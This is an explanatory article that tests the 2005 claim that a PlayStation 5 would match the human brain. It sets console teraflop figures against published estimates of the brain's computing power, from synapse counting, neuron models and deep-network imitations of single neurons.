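# Is the Human Brain Equal to a PlayStation 5? Comparisons Between Brains and Consumer Hardware

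## The PlayStation 5 claim and the quantities it compares

In May 2005 Ian Pearson, head of the futurology unit at the British telecommunications company BT, said that Sony's new games console, the PlayStation 3, was 1 per cent as powerful as a human brain. He thought a PlayStation 5 would probably equal one. Comparisons of this kind estimate the brain's computing power, usually in arithmetic operations per second, and compare it with the figure for a consumer machine. Sony began selling the PlayStation 5 in November 2020, so the console's figure can now be read from its specification sheet. The brain's figure is much harder to establish, and researchers' estimates differ by many factors of ten.

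Silicon Republic described Pearson as a computer expert at Adastral Park, BT's research centre near Ipswich. He made the PlayStation remark in an interview with the Observer on 22 May, six days after Sony announced the console in Los Angeles. The Kurzweil Library's *Digital Immortality* (2005) quotes him as saying "The new PlayStation is 1 per cent as powerful as a human brain" and, a sentence later, "PlayStation 5 will probably be as powerful as the human brain."

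Pearson used the consoles to illustrate a forecast about copying human minds into computers. He expected this to be feasible for the rich by 2050 and routine by 2075 or 2080, according to AFP's *Death Could Be Averted By 'Downloaded Brains', British Futurologist Says* (2005). IFLScience's *Are Humans Really On The Brink Of Achieving Immortality?* (2018) reported that he was still giving 2050 as the date for immortality. He also thought it possible to build a conscious computer with superhuman intelligence before 2020. He got these dates by extrapolating the recent growth of computing power, and he used the PlayStation to show how fast that growth was. Going from 1 per cent of a brain to a whole one in two console generations takes a hundredfold increase, or about tenfold per console. Pearson told the Observer that the PlayStation 3 was 35 times as powerful as the PlayStation 2, so tenfold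 may have looked like a cautious estimate.

None of the press reports explains how the 1 per cent figure was derived. In a MacRumors forum thread, *Brain downloads possible by 2050*, one reader asked how anyone was measuring "power", and whose brain Pearson had in mind. Three months after the interview, *2005 BT Technology Timeline* (Neild and Pearson, 2005) forecast a supercomputer as fast as a human brain in 2006–2010 and a desktop computer as fast as one in 2013–2017, but gave no figure for the brain's speed beside either entry.

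### Neurons, spikes and floating-point operations

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons. When the combined effect of these signals is strong enough, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike along its output fibre to its synapses, the connections through which it affects other neurons. At each synapse, the spike makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change as a person learns.

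In *A real-time simulation of the human brain*, Furber (2004) assumed 10^11 neurons with about 10^4 inputs each, which makes 10^15 synapses. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, gives a lower count of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14. The two differ more sharply on how often neurons fire, with Furber using a few tens of times a second and AI Impacts using 0.1 to 2 times a second. Both rates are far slower than a computer chip's clock, which ticks billions of times a second, but the brain has an enormous number of parts working at once.

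A computer can imitate this process with arithmetic. It can multiply each incoming spike by the strength of the synapse, add up the products, and check whether the total is high enough for the neuron to fire. This is one reason people who compare brains with computers tend to count in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number has some digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number of additions or multiplications of such numbers that a machine does each second. A gigaflop is 10^9 FLOP/s, a teraflop 10^12 and a petaflop 10^15.

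These operations use numbers of different sizes. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant decimal digits, a 32-bit number about seven and a 16-bit number about three, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 different values. Less precise arithmetic needs less circuitry, so a chip can do more of it per second. Console makers normally advertise the 32-bit speed, but the main ranking of supercomputers uses 64-bit arithmetic, which is much slower on a console. AMD's standard version of the PlayStation 5's graphics design runs 64-bit operations at a sixteenth of the 32-bit speed. At that ratio, the console would reach about 0.64 teraflops.

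The advertised figure is also a peak, the speed the chip would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy, and it can be calculated without running a program. Gematsu's *PS5 technical specifications announced* lists a graphics chip with 36 compute units, which are blocks of arithmetic circuits, and a clock that runs at up to 2.23 billion ticks a second. Each compute unit can do 64 multiplications and 64 additions per tick, so the peak is 36 × 128 × 2.23 billion, or 10.28 trillion operations a second, which Sony rounds to 10.3 teraflops. The same calculation for the PlayStation 4, with 18 units and 0.8 billion ticks a second, gives 1.84 teraflops, which also matches Sony's figure.

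Real programs fall short of the peak, often because the processor is waiting for numbers from memory. Memory holds the numbers a computer is working on, and memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second the processor can read from it or write to it. The PlayStation 5 has a bandwidth of 448 gigabytes per second. A 32-bit number takes up four bytes, so the console can fetch at most 112 billion numbers a second. To keep its arithmetic units busy, a program has to do about 92 operations with each number it fetches. Some graphics work manages this because the chip can keep numbers it needs again in small memories of its own. A program that uses each number only once will leave most of the arithmetic units idle.

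### The makers' figures

The table lists the peak speeds and memory of the three consoles in Pearson's sequence, plus the PlayStation 5 Pro, a faster version from 2024. The first two rows come from announcements by Sony Computer Entertainment (2005) and Sony Computer Entertainment (2013), and the third from PlayStation Blog's *Unveiling New Details of PlayStation 5*. For the Pro, the speed comes from Harper's *PlayStation 5 Pro specifications thoroughly explained*, the bandwidth from TweakTown's *PS5 Pro GPU explained by architect Mark Cerny*, and the memory from a leaked table that Sports Illustrated printed.

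| Console | Peak speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3 | 2 teraflops (processor 218 gigaflops, graphics chip 1.8 teraflops) | 512 MB, in two halves | 25.6 GB/s and 22.4 GB/s |
| PlayStation 4 | 1.84 teraflops | 8 GB | 176 GB/s |
| PlayStation 5 | 10.3 teraflops | 16 GB | 448 GB/s |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | 16.7 teraflops | 16 GB | 576 GB/s |

Mark Cerny, the lead architect of the PlayStation 5, has cautioned against reading too much into teraflops figures. In 2020 he pointed out that a chip with 36 compute units at 1 gigahertz and one with 48 units at 0.75 gigahertz both come to 4.6 teraflops, according to GameSpot's *Here's How Many TFLOPs PS5 Has*. The first chip would still do some jobs a third faster, because everything else on it also runs at the higher clock speed.

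Cerny returned to the subject in 2024, after the leaked table had put the Pro at 33.5 teraflops. That figure assumed that the Pro used a newer AMD design, which doubles the count of operations per clock cycle but comes nowhere near doubling game performance. Cerny called the effect "flopflation". According to Parreno's paraphrase in *Sony's Mark Cerny Debunks PS5 Pro 33 TFLOPS Rumor* (2024), the Pro has 67 per cent more arithmetic units than the PlayStation 5, and artificial tests can show it running 67 per cent faster, but a game studio might expect about 45 per cent. Gizmodo's *The PS5 Pro Is Selling Well. Sony Finally Explains How It Works* quotes him as saying "Teraflop numbers are pretty meaningless". That is too harsh here, since a peak figure still sets an upper limit on what a machine can do. But the ratio of teraflops overstates the gain even between two consoles that one company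 designed to run the same games, so a ratio between a console and a brain deserves much less trust.

### What 1 per cent implies

Using Sony's headline figure, if 2 teraflops is 1 per cent of a brain, a whole brain would be 200 teraflops, or about 19 PlayStation 5 consoles. One PlayStation 5 would be about 5 per cent of a brain, and a PlayStation 5 Pro would be 8 per cent.

The result depends heavily on numerical precision. Harper reports that the Pro reaches 67 teraflops with 16-bit numbers and 300 trillion operations a second with 8-bit ones. If a brain performs 200 trillion operations a second, the console reaches 8 per cent of that rate at 32-bit precision, 34 per cent at 16-bit and 150 per cent at 8-bit. The comparison with 200 teraflops should use the 32-bit figure, because Sony was advertising 32-bit arithmetic in 2005. Pearson's remark does not address whether a brain needs anything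 like 32-bit precision.

The PlayStation 4 is faster than the PlayStation 3, which was announced eight years earlier, even though Sony's figures are 1.84 teraflops for the newer console and 2 teraflops for the older one. The discrepancy comes from the 1.8 teraflops that Sony claimed for the PlayStation 3's graphics chip. Graphics chips of that period had programmable units, or shaders, which ran short programs written by game developers, and fixed-function hardware, which was built for single jobs such as blending the colours of neighbouring points in a texture. Fixed-function circuits multiply and add, so they can be included in an advertised total, but developers can't use them to run their own programs, including one that imitates a brain. All of the PlayStation 4's 1.84 teraflops is programmable. Sony said in 2013 that developers could apply it freely to graphics, simulation or a mixture.

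A fair comparison therefore needs the PlayStation 3's programmable speed. Sony did not publish a total, but two people worked it out in different ways.

A poster in the forum thread *Xbox 360 1 Teraflop of Performance Explained* reconstructed Sony's total from its parts. The main processor comes to 217.6 gigaflops, in line with Sony's 218. On the graphics chip, 24 units that colour pixels do 16 operations each per tick, and 8 units that position shapes do 10 each. At 550 million ticks a second, that makes 255.2 gigaflops, which brings the programmable total for both chips to 0.47 teraflops. The poster subtracted this from Sony's total and attributed the remaining 1.54 teraflops to fixed-function hardware. That attribution is partly a guess about what Sony had counted, but the programmable total does not depend on it.

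Microsoft, whose Xbox 360 was about to compete with the PlayStation 3, based its estimate on another Sony claim, that the whole system could compute 51 billion dot products a second. A dot product is a small set of multiplications and additions. In the post on its Xbox news site, Microsoft subtracted the main processor's share, converted the rest into ordinary operations, and got 228.8 gigaflops for the graphics chip. With the processor, the total is 0.45 teraflops. Microsoft had an incentive to produce a low figure, but its figure for the chip is only about 10 per cent below the forum's.

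The console that Sony sold had a slightly slower graphics chip, running at 500 MHz, which lowers the forum poster's total to 0.45 teraflops and Microsoft's to 0.43. The poster noted that the total would be 0.53 teraflops at the original clock speed if it included some small auxiliary units, and higher still if it also counted a special 16-bit operation. The commonly given figure of 0.45 teraflops is therefore a reasonable but conservative approximation.

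If 0.45 teraflops is 1 per cent of a brain, the whole brain is equivalent to 45 teraflops, and one PlayStation 5 is 23 per cent of that. The PlayStation 3 figure includes the main processor, while the PlayStation 5's 10.3 teraflops is for the graphics chip alone. Adding the PlayStation 5's main processor, which contributes about 0.9 teraflops at peak, raises its share to a quarter.

Other counts are possible. In *How many FLOPS?*, Dow credits the PlayStation 3's graphics chip with 900 gigaflops, half of Sony's figure, but argues that graphics chips should be left out because no benchmark of the time could measure what they did. The next table shows how each choice affects Pearson's claim.

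| Operations counted in the PlayStation 3 | Its speed | Brain, if that is 1 per cent | Brain in PlayStation 5 consoles | One PlayStation 5 as a share of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony's 2005 total | 2 teraflops | 200 teraflops | 19 | 5% |
| Dow's combined figure | 1.1 teraflops | 112 teraflops | 11 | 9% |
| Programmable units only | 0.45 teraflops | 45 teraflops | 4.4 | 23% |
| Main processor only | 0.218 teraflops | 22 teraflops | 2.1 | 47% |

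The 47 per cent in the bottom row is misleading because it comes from comparing the new console's graphics chip with the old console's processor. If only the processors are compared, the PlayStation 5's 0.9 teraflops is 4 per cent of a 22-teraflop brain.

Pearson's "35 times" almost certainly compares main processors only, because Dow lists the PlayStation 2 at 6.2 gigaflops, and 218 divided by 6.2 is 35. If his 1 per cent also referred to the main processor, he put the brain at only 22 teraflops. But the BT timeline placed the first supercomputer as fast as a brain in 2006–2010, and IBM's Blue Gene/L, then the fastest supercomputer in the world, had already reached about 137 teraflops by June 2005. A figure of 200 teraflops therefore fits the timeline much better than 22 or 45. Larger estimates were also in circulation. Bradbury (2002), in an online message that predicted consoles of about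 1 teraflop by 2005, put the brain at roughly a petaflop, which is 97 PlayStation 5 consoles.

This affects how one should correct the claim. If Pearson started from a brain of 200 teraflops and divided Sony's 2 teraflops by it, his mistake was in the console's figure. The PlayStation 3 then had about 0.2 per cent of the brain's computing power by his estimate, and the PlayStation 5 has 5 per cent. The PlayStation 5 reaches a quarter of a brain only if one keeps his 1 per cent for the PlayStation 3 and lowers the estimate for the brain to match. The first reading seems more likely, but even the second, which is more favourable to him, leaves the PlayStation 5 short by a factor of four. Pearson needed a hundredfold increase over two generations. Counting programmable operations, Sony delivered about fourfold from the PlayStation 3 to the PlayStation 4 and between fivefold and sixfold from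 there to the PlayStation 5, or about 23-fold in all.

### What "as powerful as" could mean

All of this takes for granted that 1 per cent of a brain means something, and it could mean several things.

The comparison is absurd if taken literally as a contest in arithmetic. A person with pencil and paper needs seconds to multiply two long numbers, while the PlayStation 3 could do hundreds of billions of operations in one second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* makes a related point about benchmarks: a computer can represent many different networks and pass signals around them, but nobody knows how to use a brain that flexibly. Expressing the brain's performance in FLOP/s requires translating what it does into operations it does not literally perform.

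One way to compare a brain with a computer is to estimate how much arithmetic the computer would need to simulate the brain, neuron by neuron and synapse by synapse. Furber counted neurons and their inputs to find out how large a machine this would take. The estimate depends on how much detail the simulation has to include. This comparison is the most directly relevant to Pearson's forecast about copying minds, since a copied mind would presumably have to run as a simulation of this kind.

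One can instead ask how much computation it would take to do what a person does, such as recognising a face or holding a conversation, by any method. A program might do this with far less arithmetic than a simulation of every synapse, just as a pocket calculator does sums without imitating neurons. It might also need more, if its programmers have found only an inefficient method.

Pearson moved between these senses without saying so. The BT timeline lists them separately, with a desktop computer as fast as a brain by 2017 at the latest, robots mentally superior to humans in the 2030s, and an "artificial brain" in the 2040s. On that schedule, a machine could match a brain's speed a decade or more before it could do what a brain does. In the interview, though, Pearson discussed the PlayStation's speed alongside a forecast of a conscious computer with superhuman intelligence before 2020, which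 would require much more than speed.

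## Estimates from counting synapses and modelling neurons

AI Impacts found that published estimates of the computing power needed to do what a brain does range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. The lowest is a tenth of a PlayStation 5, and the highest is nearly a quadrillion of them. The most common way to produce such an estimate is the mechanistic method, in which the estimator works out how much arithmetic a computer would need to model the brain's parts closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do. In its simplest form, the method multiplies three numbers:

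FLOP/s = synapses × average spikes per second × operations per spike at a synapse

Joseph Carlsmith estimated these numbers in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI systems might match people at various tasks. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts, mostly neuroscientists. He multiplied 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spike per second and about 1 to 100 operations per spike. The low values give 10^13 FLOP/s, or one PlayStation 5, and the high values give 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 PlayStation 5s.

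Pearson's claim is therefore at the very bottom of the range. Whether it belongs there depends on the three inputs, some of which are better supported than others.

### Where the inputs come from

The brain has about 86 billion neurons, and most estimates range from 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. Synapses are hard to count because they are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see them, and because they start to decay soon after death. Even the best estimates are currently uncertain by a factor of about ten.

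The assumed firing rate has changed most since the early estimates. In 1998 Nick Bostrom used an average of 100 spikes a second, a rate that some neurons can exceed. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations a second at each connection. Recordings from living animals usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second. Even these rates may be higher than the true average, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire at all.

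The best evidence on firing rates comes from the brain's energy supply, which limits how many spikes neurons can produce. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that neurons in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, have enough energy for an average of 0.16 spikes a second. Even when he chose every assumption to underestimate the energy a spike uses, he got only 0.94. An average of 13 would take more energy than the whole body uses, so Furber's figure of a few tens of spikes a second looks much too high. Carlsmith gave these calculations the most weight. If he is wrong and the average is 10, the top of his range rises to 10^18 FLOP/s, or 97,000 PlayStation 5s.

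The number of operations per spike is the least certain input. The simplest estimate is one. A spike either happens or doesn't, so a program can skip the multiplication and add the synapse's strength to a running total that represents the receiving neuron's voltage.

Real synapses are more complicated. A spike opens channels in the receiving neuron's membrane that let charged particles through for some milliseconds, so the effect on the voltage rises and fades. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 operations for modelling this. Synapses are also unreliable. The chance that a spike releases any chemical messenger varies from below 10 per cent at some terminals to above 90 per cent at others. Drawing a random number takes little computation, so imitating this should not add much, though the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that the brain might be using the randomness in more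 complicated ways. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 operations covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for anything else the model leaves out.

These operations need not be very precise. One study found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. Lower precision favours newer hardware such as the PlayStation 5 Pro, which can do 300 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That is 30 times the low estimate, and matching the high estimate would take about 330 of these consoles instead of the 6,000 needed at 32-bit precision.

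The formula also assumes that a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives, which on Carlsmith's figures happens at most once a second. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, often a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. At one operation per update, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses then need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, or 10,000 to 97,000 PlayStation 5s. Carlsmith acknowledges that a lot depends on this choice. Counting only spikes is reasonable if a synapse does nothing important between them, but slow chemical changes that affect learning might be going on there all the time.

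### The neuron's own processing

The formula leaves out the computation needed to determine when a neuron fires, which can be similar in amount to the computation for its synapses. The brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, but a synapse receives a spike once a second or less, while a simulation may have to check a neuron's voltage hundreds or thousands of times a second.

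The computation needed to determine whether a neuron fires depends on the model. The table shows how much computation several models require for 10^11 neurons. Carlsmith took the operation counts for the second and third models from a 2004 comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich.

| Model of a neuron | Operations | Whole brain | PlayStation 5 consoles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold, as in artificial neural networks | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 FLOP/s | 1 |
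| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 every millisecond | 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 130 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 every 0.1 milliseconds | 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 12,000 |
| Detailed model with branches | perhaps 10^10 every millisecond | perhaps 10^24 FLOP/s | 100 billion |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model is a set of equations for the flow of charged particles through a neuron's membrane. Izhikevich replaced them with two simpler equations that he argues can still produce the same firing patterns. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more than a brain model needs and uses it as his high estimate. His low estimate uses the simple threshold, and the range for firing decisions is again 10^13 to 10^17.

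He has some evidence for stopping there. In laboratory tests, simplified models have predicted between 60 and 82 per cent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, the main type of neuron in the cortex. But the experimenters usually injected current straight into the cell body. In a living brain, most signals arrive on the dendrites, the branching fibres that carry a neuron's incoming synapses. Signals that arrive close together on a dendrite can amplify one another, and some branches produce spikes of their own.

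Dario Amodei, who was advising Open Philanthropy at the time, suggested why modelling dendrites might still take little compute. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. A model without dendrites uses 1,000 operations to add them up, then perhaps 10 more to calculate how strongly the neuron responds. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each branch adds up 100 of them and applies its own 10-operation response before passing the result to the cell body. The total rises from 1,010 operations to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more branching points than inputs, so even the most elaborate tree would multiply the number of operations by only about 11.

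The argument assumes that the model without dendrites already performs an operation for every input at every time step, so it works less well with Carlsmith's own way of counting. If that model performs operations only when spikes arrive, a neuron with 1,000 inputs may need just one addition per millisecond, and updating a hundred branches every millisecond would account for most of the computation. Carlsmith points this out himself and calls dendrites probably the largest uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions require.

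### Learning and other signals

The estimate also needs to include changes in the synapses, because many things people do depend on learning. The amount of computation this takes depends on how the brain learns, which neuroscientists have not agreed on. Under a Hebbian rule, which changes a synapse's strength according to the activity of the neurons on either side of it, each update takes perhaps three to five operations. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to an error. This adds about as much computation as running the network takes. Some more elaborate models give each synapse several interacting variables so that new memories do not wipe out old ones, which might multiply the computation by 2 to 30.

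Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per spike for learning. Some of the changes involved are so slow that they should require almost no computation. In adult mice, for instance, only 3 to 5 per cent of the small spines that carry synapses disappeared and formed over two weeks. But the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also be adjusting its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the membrane. If so, the allowance would have to be larger, because there are many more ion channels than synapses.

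Carlsmith adds nothing to his estimate for the brain's other ways of sending signals. Neuropeptides are chemicals that drift between cells and affect whole groups of neurons, but a neuron may need to fire several hundred times to release one packet of them. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons and seem to process some information. But by one estimate, each non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron, so glia are unlikely to do most of the brain's processing.

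Carlsmith thus allows up to 10^17 FLOP/s each for synapses, firing decisions and learning. These maximums add up to 3 × 10^17, or 29,000 PlayStation 5s, but he leaves the total at 10^17 because the inputs are too rough for a factor of three to matter much. He also chose the three ranges with one another in mind, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Carlsmith's probabilities

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 97 PlayStation 5s, is enough to do everything a human brain can do, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10 per cent. He does not regard either figure as the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s, because he finds that term too vague to define a single number.

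He also gave probabilities for the narrower question of how much computing power is needed to run a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each doing roughly the job of the original.

| Computing power needed | PlayStation 5 consoles | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^13 FLOP/s | Less than 1 | 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | 1 to 100 | 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 100 to 10,000 | 30% |
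| 10^17 to 10^21 | 10,000 to 100 million | 20% |
| Above 10^21 | More than 100 million | 5% |

On these figures, there is about a 15 per cent chance that one PlayStation 5 can do arithmetic fast enough to run such a model. This assumes that the console always runs at its peak speed and has as much memory as it needs. The probabilities are one person's judgement, and he says they kept changing as he came across new evidence. With this much uncertainty, 10^15 can't be quoted as a measured value.

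### The gaming-card argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that even Carlsmith's middle figures are too high. He thinks at most 10^14 spikes arrive at the brain's synapses each second, a tenth of Carlsmith's upper value. He treats 10^14 FLOP/s, or about 10 PlayStation 5s, as a very conservative upper bound on what a machine with human-level general intelligence would need. He compares this with the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that can do 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or about 8 PlayStation 5s.

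One reader objected that a graphics card and a brain do very different kinds of operation. The card reaches its top speed when it multiplies large tables of numbers in which every entry matters. But a neuron in the cortex connects to only a small fraction of its neighbours, so a table of all the possible connections would consist mostly of zeros, and the card would spend most of its time multiplying by them. The reader estimated that a brain of 10^14 synapses would need a table of 10^15 entries, processed 100 times a second. That comes to 10^17 FLOP/s, or 10,000 PlayStation 5s.

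Skipping the zeros would only partly solve the problem, because the card would then have to fetch each synapse's strength from memory for a single use. At one byte per operation, it would have to read 10^14 bytes a second, about 100 times what an RTX 4090 can. A PlayStation 5 reads 448 gigabytes a second, so the same job would take 223 consoles, although 10 would be enough for the arithmetic.

Byrnes replied, in effect, that a program doesn't have to include one virtual neuron for each real one, and that there may be no good reason to write it that way. If the brain represents an object by a scattered set of active neurons from a huge pool, a program could give the object a serial number instead. Neurons in the cortex also form small columns of about 100 cells, and a programmer who knew what a column did could write a routine for it without modelling the cells. Byrnes pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's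 language model from 2020, as evidence that the brain is not unusually efficient in its use of computation. He estimates that two passes through GPT-3 take about a tenth of the operations that the brain's language areas perform in 0.3 seconds, and guesses that the model and the brain areas accomplish a vaguely comparable amount of useful thinking with those operations.

The objection is sound if the aim is to simulate a brain synapse by synapse, and Byrnes doesn't dispute this in his reply. His 10^14 is a claim about what a well-designed program could do. It depends on programmers finding the shortcuts he has in mind, so it isn't a bound in the way a physical limit is. Carlsmith's probabilities imply a 55 per cent chance that a model keeping every neuron and synapse would need more than 10^15.

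### One neuron as a deep network

The main evidence for much higher figures comes from the neuroscientists David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, who asked how large an artificial network must be to imitate a single neuron. They released a first version of their results in 2019 and the final paper in 2021.

The researchers worked with a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. According to Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power*, they used the model's equations to calculate how the neuron would respond to thousands of randomly generated inputs. They then trained artificial neural networks on these inputs and responses to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the voltage in the cell body and whether the neuron would fire.

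Small networks did badly, but a network of seven layers, each 128 units wide and processing the results of the one before, closely matched the neuron. It explained 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage, and its AUC for predicting spikes was 0.991. AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment when the neuron fires than to one when it doesn't, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

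Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, a type of channel found at synapses. They let more current through when the dendrite around them is already excited, so inputs that arrive near one another can have a greater effect together than the sum of their separate effects. When the researchers removed this effect from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

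Carlsmith calculated the computation needed to run the seven-layer network. Its first layer takes in 1,278 synapses over 35 time steps and feeds 128 units, which takes 5.7 million multiplications. The other six layers add 3.4 million. Each multiplication comes with an addition, and the network must run a thousand times a second, so one neuron needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. A PlayStation 5 at its peak could run about 500 such neurons. Multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain, which would take 190 million consoles.

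That multiplication overestimates the total because it treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. About 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most are small cells with few synapses. The cortex has about 10 to 20 billion neurons. Counting those alone gives 2 to 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or 20 to 40 million PlayStation 5s, which is still thousands of times Carlsmith's upper figure.

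The result also depends on what the network has to predict. *Dendrites and Efficiency* explains that earlier researchers tried to match only a neuron's average firing rate over time. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel found that a two-layer network could do this, with one layer for the dendrites and one for the cell body. In one such test, a two-layer network explained 94 per cent of the variation in a detailed model's response, compared with 82 per cent for a single-layer network. So a small network may be enough if the rest of the brain responds only to a neuron's average rate. The seven layers matter if it responds to the exact millisecond of each spike.

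Two other points count against taking 10^21 at face value. Beniaguev and his colleagues called their network an upper bound, since a better search might find a smaller one that does the same job. They also trained it to imitate a computer model of a neuron, and nobody knows how closely that model matches a living cell under natural conditions. In an early version of the work, the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the model, whose equations take a lot of computation to solve. Carlsmith used that ratio to get the very rough 10^24 in the last row of the table of neuron models.

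### Human neurons and rat neurons

In 2026 Ido Aizenbud, Daniela Yoeli and colleagues, including Beniaguev and Segev, extended this approach to human cells. Their paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*, introduces a score for how hard a neuron is to imitate.

The earlier study had looked for a network large enough to fit one neuron. This time the researchers kept the size of the network fixed and compared how well it did on different neurons. The trained networks, which they released as *FCI neuron TCNs*, cover 24 neuron models. For each of them, the team trained a network of three layers, 128 units wide, three times from different random starting points. They converted the AUC for predicting spikes into a Functional Complexity Index:

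FCI = log10(1000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ log10(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

A higher score means that a neuron is harder to predict. A neuron scores 1 if the network predicts it with an AUC of 0.9, 0.5 if the AUC is 0.99, and 0 if it is 0.999.

Human pyramidal neurons scored significantly higher than those of rats. The study's preprint, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, attributes this mainly to the larger surface and different branching of human dendrites, and to NMDA receptors that differ in density and respond more nonlinearly. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* gives an average total dendrite length of 11.6 millimetres for human pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, against 5.5 millimetres in rodents. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares one representative neuron from each species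 and reports that the networks did worse on the human cell at every depth tested, so the gap in predictability does not depend on using three layers.

This matters for the 10^21 estimate, which is based on a rat neuron. A network that imitated a human neuron equally well would presumably have to be larger. The index doesn't show how much larger, because it measures the errors of a network of fixed size, and those errors can't be converted into FLOP/s.

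*The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* (Dolan, 2026) reported the findings as evidence that human abilities may come from the complexity of single cells as well as their number. That is possible, but a cell that is hard to predict is not necessarily doing a lot of useful computing. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but could not be used to do a supercomputer's work. To show that the extra complexity makes people cleverer, someone would have to find a task that human neurons perform because of it.

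### How much a model has to copy

The estimates rise as the model includes more detail, and there is no obvious place to stop. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, estimated what emulating a whole brain would take at different levels of detail, three of which are most relevant here.

| Level of detail | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | PlayStation 5 consoles |
|---|---|---|---|
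| Spiking neural network | Spikes and the strengths of synapses | 10^18 | 97,000 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 970 million |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals in each part as well | 10^25 | 970 billion |

Their full list runs from 10^15 for a model of groups of neurons to 10^43 for one that follows single molecules. The figures are rough. Carlsmith notes that the 10^18 figure doesn't fit the method behind the other rows, because 10^15 synapses with 10 operations each, updated 1,000 times a second, would need 10^19. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants tended to think that the right level lay between the first and last rows of the table. They weren't a representative sample of neuroscientists, since they had come out of interest in the subject.

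Those who favour more detail argue that researchers don't know enough to leave anything out. They don't know what task most brain circuits perform, so they can't tell whether a simplified version still performs it. The successes of simple models may also be misleading, because most come from the eye and other places where inputs and outputs are easy to measure. The circuits that nobody has managed to model simply may be too complex for simple models. Some neurons are also very precise. Cells in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than 10 microseconds, a hundredth of the time step in many simulations.

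A good reply is that mechanistic estimates based on synapses or ion channels could be far too high, as a similar estimate would be for a computer chip. Nvidia's V100 graphics chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might allow one operation per transistor per tick and conclude that it performs 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

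Some features of the brain suggest that a computer could do the same work without copying every detail. A group of thousands of neighbouring neurons often behaves as if it had only about ten independent variables, perhaps because many unreliable cells are representing the same thing. In the stomach of a crab or lobster, a circuit of about 30 neurons controls the muscles with a steady rhythm. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a small part of this circuit and found that very different settings could produce nearly the same rhythm, so reproducing it wouldn't require copying one animal's settings exactly. But Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, warns that its details help it switch smoothly between modes, and most computer models fail to capture that.

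Noise also makes it unlikely that every spike matters. In one large simulation, adding a single spike changed the firing of the whole network within half a second. Real brains constantly gain and lose spikes at random and still work, so much of what they do can't depend on the exact pattern of spikes. This weakens the case for the seven-layer network, which had to predict individual spikes to the millisecond.

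Artificial neural networks offer another reason to doubt that complex neurons are essential. Their units do little more than add up inputs and apply a threshold, yet the networks can perform very complex tasks. Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power* (2026) suggests that future AI might use units more like biological neurons. Such units might improve AI, but the success of simple ones shows that much of what brains do is possible without complex neurons.

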